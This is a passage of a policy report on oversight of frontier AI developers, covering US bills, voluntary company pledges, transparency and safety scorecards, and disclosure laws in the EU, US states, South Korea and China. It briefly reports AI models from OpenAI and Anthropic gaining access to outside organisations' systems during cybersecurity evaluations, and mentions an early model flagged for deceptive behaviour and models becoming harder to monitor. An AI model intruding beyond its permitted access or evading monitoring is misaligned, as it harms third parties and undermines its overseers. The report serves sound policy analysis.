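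The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as a single national standard focused on the largest developers (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill won over some critics of the earlier draft. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called that draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

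King also found two gaps in its coverage. First, a developer counts as large or very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A start-up that had spent $12 billion and earned $40 million over three years would be neither. It would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or any audits. King would make either threshold sufficient. Second, a model counts as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay under it would escape the law.

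State legislators objected most to the earlier draft's effect on their own laws, and more than 200 of them from 42 states signed a letter against it. King reads the FRONTIER Act's narrower clause as blocking only new state rules. The text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new", so a court might have to decide whether California could keep enforcing SB 53.

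The bill's prospects looked uncertain in the autumn. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session in September and, after the Hugging Face intrusion, new language on containing models. At the start of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no action since July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

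### Private auditors with public duties

The FRONTIER Act would divide the work among several parties. A licensed IVO would examine each very large developer, the Under Secretary would write the rules and license the IVOs, the Attorney General would sue for penalties, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue.

The IVO would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover models the company used only internally. It would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether they were adequate. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

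If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days and, after a written finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly address Loesel's fear of officials using informal leverage to extract concessions.

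The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the auditor's judgement, because the IVO must decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous procedure, but no test can show how large a speed-up in drug discovery would justify a small chance of mass death. British MPs thought ministers should make that kind of decision. Under the bill, a private firm would make it first, and different firms might accept different levels of risk.

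The company would also choose its own IVO. King expects competition to reward good auditors because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, but it would also reward lenient auditors, which some developers would prefer. The bill's main safeguard is that an IVO must lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. Victims of a disaster could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might enter the business without some such immunity, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent to leniency. A good early test would be whether IVOs that demand costly changes keep their clients.

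### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

OpenAI would keep testing and standard-writing together. Under its blueprint, CAISI would run compulsory evaluations before release, develop the testing methods and certify private assessors. OpenAI also wants a civilian agency in charge, whereas the White House order of June 2026 gave the job to the NSA (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks civilian and mostly unclassified testing is less likely to turn into a licensing system.

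Khan doubts that the United States needs private assessors yet. They make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme that uses private firms to assess cloud services. But there are only about five frontier developers, and few qualified AI auditors. Government staff could probably start sooner, would not depend on the companies for fees, and would have easier access to the classified information that some tests need. Khan accepts that a mixed system might become reasonable as the number of models grows.

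Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks amounts to an industry regime. Shutting the companies out would be a mistake, because they have much of the expertise. Khan instead proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. Whoever chooses the test largely decides which models count as dangerous, so these safeguards would help under any of the proposals.

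Mowshowitz likes much of the plan but worries about enforcement. He thinks fines of a million dollars are far too small and wants the government to be able to force compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, one violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, less than 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earned $50 billion that year. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

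Both critics worry about giving up state laws too early. Khan fears that Congress will displace them before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act would restrict the states immediately, but its own duties would take effect slowly. If it became law in January 2027 and officials met every deadline, the licensing rules would appear around July. Even if the first IVO got its licence that month, very large developers would have until July 2028 to hire one. The gap would be tolerable if existing state laws stayed in force, but that depends on the meaning of the undefined word "new".

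### The nuclear and transport precedents

Supporters of separation can cite the breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954, Congress expected the commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety, and critics thought it put promotion first. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories questioned its safety criteria. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation passed to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while promotion and most research went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

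This split separated promotion from regulation, but the same Act gave the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its own research office so that it would not have to depend on the promoters for its science. The precedent is therefore a good argument against letting CAISI license auditors while it also works for American dominance in standards, but a poor one for creating a rule-maker without a laboratory.

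By the same reasoning, the FRONTIER Act doesn't separate these functions enough. CAISI and the Under Secretary would both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who would also control the emergency power and whose department exists largely to promote American business. The official who wanted American models to win foreign markets would also decide whether to suspend one. Even a complete split may not change a regulator's habits quickly. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the nuclear regulator.

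The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer match for an evaluation institute. It investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't issue rules. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent from 1975 so that it could freely criticise the department's regulations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days. By the board's own count, regulators and companies have acted on about four in five of all its recommendations.

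Unlike CAISI, the board can subpoena evidence. Its reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate, but regulators may act on anything it finds. By contrast, H.R. 9363 would provide no right to evidence and would bar regulators from using what companies share. An AI institute on the board's model could demand a system and its test records and publish its findings, but it could not fine anyone.

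Crash investigators have an easier task in one respect, because they usually explain an accident that has already happened, and few people deny that something went wrong. An AI institute would often warn of harm that nobody had seen yet, days before a profitable release, so regulators might find its advice easier to ignore.

### A rule-maker without testers

Whoever writes rules about tests needs to know which tests work. People who run tests learn which questions a model has memorised, which prompts reveal a hidden ability and which results can't be reproduced. Much of this knowledge never appears in a published method. If the testers work for a different body, the rule-maker may have to learn it from the companies, which have far more staff and an interest in the outcome.

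The FRONTIER Act would expose its Under Secretary to this problem. Before licensing an IVO, the office would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan, including its benchmarks, was adequate. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences. But it creates the office in a single line of its definitions and gives it no budget or special power to hire technical staff.

The office would also have only 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing auditors and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report, and to set up confidential channels for incident reports. By Mark and Scher's figures, White House review and public comment alone can take longer than that for a significant rule. A new office would either miss its deadline or borrow heavily from what companies already do, and the borrowed rules might change very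 little.

King responds that CAISI can supply the methods. That is plausible, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require the Under Secretary to consult CAISI or explain a decision to ignore it. However, if the Commerce Secretary has published methods relevant to an imminent risk, the Act would require officials to apply them to the model before the Secretary makes the finding needed for a final suspension order. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its published methods might qualify.

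Congress could close more of the gap by copying the transport board's 90-day rule. When CAISI found that a required test had stopped working, the Under Secretary would have 90 days to accept its recommendation or publish reasons for refusing. This would keep the rule-maker from quietly ignoring the testers, without giving CAISI power over companies. It would work only if CAISI had the money to run the tests and was free to publish unwelcome results. Under H.R. 9363, CAISI's director would decide whether to publish, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director and also oversee the Under Secretary being criticised.

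## How much companies disclose without a legal duty

Since 2023, the leading developers have signed at least five sets of promises about testing their models and telling others what they find. None has a stated penalty for breaking it, so the companies' record since then is the best available evidence of what they disclose when no law requires it.

### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks with governments, and reporting publicly on each model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. The text set no dates and assigned nobody to check compliance. It covered only models more powerful than the industry's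 best at the time or, for the companies that signed in September, more powerful than their own best.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Companies could hold back details that would create danger or give away trade secrets. This time they had a deadline, the next summit in Paris in February 2025, which seems to have prompted several of them to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, and xAI posted a draft.

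The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, has no deadlines. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". But they support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that has never allowed outside evaluation could sign without changing anything. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, but they don't specify the format or who will write it.

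In the Paris text, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The promise has no effect where no such standard exists. But a government could recognise one, perhaps written by its own evaluation institute, and ask the signatories to follow it without first passing a law.

The list of signatories has changed since the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and says others may still join. The Dutch list, from a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. xAI is on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French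 safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

In late September, Google, Meta and xAI had already joined Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but said it left questions unanswered.

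The Joint Commitment gained deadlines on 3 December. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies are to have safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding. Even so, the public could notice a missed deadline, since anyone will be able to ask the six companies in January who their evaluators are.

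### Did companies keep the White House pledges?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of compliance. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own words. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for an item only if the company itself had published enough evidence for it by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

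The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government, through their agreements with CAISI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

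A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it hadn't described how. The scores also don't distinguish a safety test that went unreported from one that was never run. Some of the scoring was generous. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that don't make models for generating them got the points automatically.

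The study also can't show what the pledges changed, because we don't know what the companies would have done without them. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future pledges require each company to report, perhaps after six months, what it has done to meet them. The Paris Call, written more than a year later, has no such requirement.

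### The fall in transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly. It gives 13 companies a point for each item they disclose from a list of 100, ranging from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

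The 17-point drop exaggerates the change in disclosure. The researchers rewrote many of the items for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, all of which came in below average. Companies' willingness to take part also affected the result. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, often with new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

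But some of the fall was real. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral and Meta account for 66 of the 93 points these six companies lost, so the fall looks more like two companies changing course than a general retreat. Harder items may explain part of even those losses, but they can't explain why a company would stop disclosing a fact it used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

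The index covers much more than safety, so a health ministry can learn little from IBM's score of 95 about whether anyone tested IBM's models for biological risk. The index also found that most companies publish test results for both abilities and risks, but often leave out details that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a test score comes from memorization.

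### Grades for safety

The latest scorecard of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

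Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three did better on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also concern the institute's own projects. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with that campaign, even if it withheld no information.

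The index is also the best check on the Seoul promise, which seven of the nine companies had signed. Sixteen months after the deadline, Z.ai had still not published a safety framework, and the institute was asking Mistral for a full one. The other five had published and updated theirs, but the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the EU and US states approached. It is therefore hard to say how much of what these companies publish from 2026 onward is still voluntary.

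The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argues that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. This supports Senator Wiener's distrust of promises that companies can rewrite. But a duty to disclose would have exposed the retreat without preventing it, because a company can abandon a promise openly. Reviewers spotted these changes because the companies had published their frameworks.

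| Company | White House items met by end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency in 2025, out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety grade in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group (average 36) | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| Apple | 13% | Not scored | Not graded |
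| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group (average 15) | F |

A single score is not enough to judge a company's disclosure. DeepSeek, for example, discloses about as much overall as some leading American companies, but it has no published safety framework. A law that required only "transparency" might let such a company describe its training methods at length and omit dangerous-capability tests.

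### Late and missing reports

Averages also don't show how much a company discloses when it rushes a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model report. It published the first one on 16 April, a six-page document with few details of the safety tests. Google explained that the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it had honoured them.

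The parliamentarians had a good case on the purpose of the commitments but a weaker one on their wording. In the Seoul text, companies agreed to be open about how they assess risk, but not specifically to publish a report on the day of release. For three weeks, the public could use the model but couldn't read what Google had found in testing it. A standard that counted the first day of public access as the release, whatever the company called it, would have settled the argument.

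OpenAI went further that April when it released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, with no system card. The company said the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. The 2023 White House pledge covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on whether "current" refers to 2023, in which case GPT-4.1 was covered, or to the time of each release, in which case OpenAI was probably right.

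xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card only the following month. None of these delays shows that a company skipped its tests, and no known harm followed from them. They do show that a company which decides for itself what counts as a release, or as a frontier model, can postpone a report when it is busy. The gap matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

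### When companies report on themselves

The disclosures of summer 2026 are better evidence for the voluntary approach. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three, in which its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

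The two companies' announcements deserve different weight. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion, so the story might well have come out anyway. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach before its announcement had noticed anything, so the public would probably never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic also said it was arranging for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts.

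Anthropic took much longer to find the three incidents than to report them. The earliest dated from April, but the company only looked for them after a rival's announcement. It went public six days after identifying all three, well within the 15 days it has proposed as a legal limit for reporting serious incidents. A reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference, but a duty to monitor test records as they come in might have uncovered the first incident in the spring.

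Outsiders cannot count the incidents that other developers found and did not disclose. They also cannot distinguish a company that never searched its records from one that searched and found nothing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total. It would help if companies had to report how much they searched as well as what they found.

### Long reports and resident evaluators

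Some companies publish far more than they have promised. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. It reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4. Few outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had left this out.

A report's length alone is weak evidence of how much a company discloses, as the problem with test questions in training data shows, and a 120-page report can hide an awkward result more easily than a short one. But supporters of voluntary disclosure fear that under a binding rule, companies would stop publishing evaluators' warnings about the companies' own products.

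In autumn 2026 the two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, said that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and Transluce and Goodfire, two companies that study the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

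This is close to what the FRONTIER Act would require of licensed auditors, and it happened well before that bill could require any developer to hire one. An evaluator who can read internal records can also find out whether a company ran tests it never reported, which none of the three scorecards can show.

The comparison with bank examiners makes METR's arrangement with Anthropic look more secure than it is. Banks are legally required to admit examiners, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because the company wants it there. Such access can lapse, as UK AISI's did in September. The company's rights to redact and delay reports are reasonable, since a report might contain trade secrets or help an attacker. But they would be easier to trust if each report stated how many passages the company had removed, why, and how long it had delayed publication. Even a month's delay could mean that a warning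 is published after the model it concerns has been released.

### Why some companies disclose more

How much a company discloses depends partly on who its customers are. The three most transparent companies in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may well ask for documents before they buy. Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers or to both. Whether a company publishes its models' weights explains less. Among companies that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

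A company's location doesn't explain much either. Mistral is based in the EU, which has the strictest AI law of any major market, and came last in the safety index. American companies scored only slightly better than others on transparency.

Companies also seem to watch their closest rivals. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI announced its resident evaluators a month after Anthropic did. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much the same things, though Anthropic includes some that OpenAI leaves out. They found that Amazon's and Google's disclosures are also very similar. All four companies and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The five finished together in the middle of the transparency index, and the researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little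 from a high one. Forum members also scored better on the White House pledges, though this may be because careful companies are more likely to join. The six companies that were members at the time averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten signatories averaged 41 per cent.

None of this explains why Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies covered by all three editions of the transparency index, since it sold mainly to consumers and advertisers throughout. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much priority a company gives it, rather than any industry-wide pressure. If so, managers at Anthropic or IBM can reverse their companies' current openness, and a government that relies on it may get no warning.

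## What the binding laws require and what they have changed

The European Union, three American states, South Korea and China have laws requiring some disclosure about AI models. Most of these laws are very new. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. By early December 2026, no fine for withholding safety information about a frontier model had become public in Europe or the United States. The visible effects so far are in what companies file and publish, and in how officials have used their new right to ask questions.

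| Law | Who it covers | What the developer must disclose | To whom, and by when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documents and a summary of training data; for the largest models, also serious incidents | Training summary to the public; incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; most other documents on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
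| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report with each new model, risks from internal use, critical incidents | Framework and model reports to the public; internal-use summaries every three months and incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
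| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions | Results of risk assessment and risk management | The science minister, on terms the minister sets | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

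### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm across a whole society. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model from theft and "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

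These duties are broad, and the code of practice makes them specific. The AI Office organised the drafting by independent experts, who took comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, they assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They then send the office a report with the test results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

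The code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The public is entitled to see much less than the regulator. Companies that sign the code must publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a risk. A missing public document is therefore weak evidence of a breach. Mistral, for example, signed the code, so the AI Office may already have had the full safety framework that the Future of Life Institute asked for.

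By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. It must still report cybersecurity breaches, but is not bound by the code's five-day deadline for doing so.

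### Three American states

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The duty to comply makes the company's own commitments legally binding. The company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

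With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, including models that nobody outside the company has seen.

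New York copied most of this, but only after its governor negotiated a weaker RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

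In some ways New York's law is still stricter than California's. California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each risk topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that removes something from a public report must describe what kind of information it cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. The new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers will fund, can also write regulations and consider further reporting duties, so disclosure requirements could expand without another vote by the legislature.

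Illinois went furthest with SB 315, enacted on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of the company's published documents and must judge whether the company substantially complied, but that a company with a weak framework could still pass.

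None of the three states gives these jobs to an AI evaluation body. California's reports go to its emergency services office, and New York's go to a financial regulator. These offices can receive and forward a report on a model's ability to evade monitoring, but they would probably need help from CAISI or outside experts to judge whether the underlying tests were sound.

### South Korea and China

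Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, operators of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science minister. The minister can investigate and order corrections, but an operator that disobeys risks a fine of at most 30 million won. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The Act doesn't require operators to publish these results, so the public may learn little from them.

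China requires more before launch, but mostly about different risks. Public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. More than 300 had registered by the end of 2024. The technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. Many of the questions concern forbidden political content, so the test measures compliance with censorship as well as safety. A service that breaks the rules can be suspended. Only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

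### How voluntary standards gain legal force

China's technical standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to decide which services may launch. The Western laws also give force to voluntary documents, though usually less directly.

In California and New York, a framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. In its analysis of an early version of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could mention NIST's guidelines and explain that it follows only some of them. But if its framework promises to run uplift studies by NIST's method, skipping one could lead to a penalty, because the law requires the developer to comply with its framework. That is true even though NIST wrote the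 method as voluntary guidance. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less, so the law may reward vague frameworks.

Both states also let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own incident-reporting rules, provided it is about as strict. Developers may then choose to follow the substitute, but under the New York text, a developer that has declared this choice breaks state law if it fails to meet the substitute's standards. If CAISI wrote suitable guidance on incidents, New York could make it enforceable without giving CAISI any power over companies. This is close to the separation that Daniel King recommends for Washington.

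The EU's code has a more formal role, because the Act lets developers rely on it until European standards bodies produce an official standard. A developer that followed that standard would be legally presumed to have met the duties it covered. The code's deadlines and test requirements may therefore be provisional, and whoever drafts the official standard could change what developers have to do in practice to comply.

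### An American duty that lasted a year

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. President Biden created it in October 2023 through an executive order under the Defense Production Act, the emergency supply law. From January 2024, companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also tied the tests to guidance that NIST was to write, so here too a voluntary document would have gained legal force.

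The order gave the department only 90 days to start collecting reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation that would have required reports every three months, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty lapsed without a vote in Congress being needed. If the department had completed the regulation, his officials would normally have had to propose its repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court could review.

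An executive order can therefore start disclosure much faster than a statute, but it is better suited to an emergency than to a lasting standard, because companies have little reason to build a reporting system around a rule that the next president may cancel. The episode also left almost no evidence of whether the reports were useful, because companies filed them confidentially.

### How officials have used their powers

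The Commission used its new powers in the first month it had them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had sent formal questions to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they kept people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Wang and colleagues found that companies had published little about how they prevented model theft.

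A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In November it sent further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

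Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or found a violation.

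#### Which incidents count

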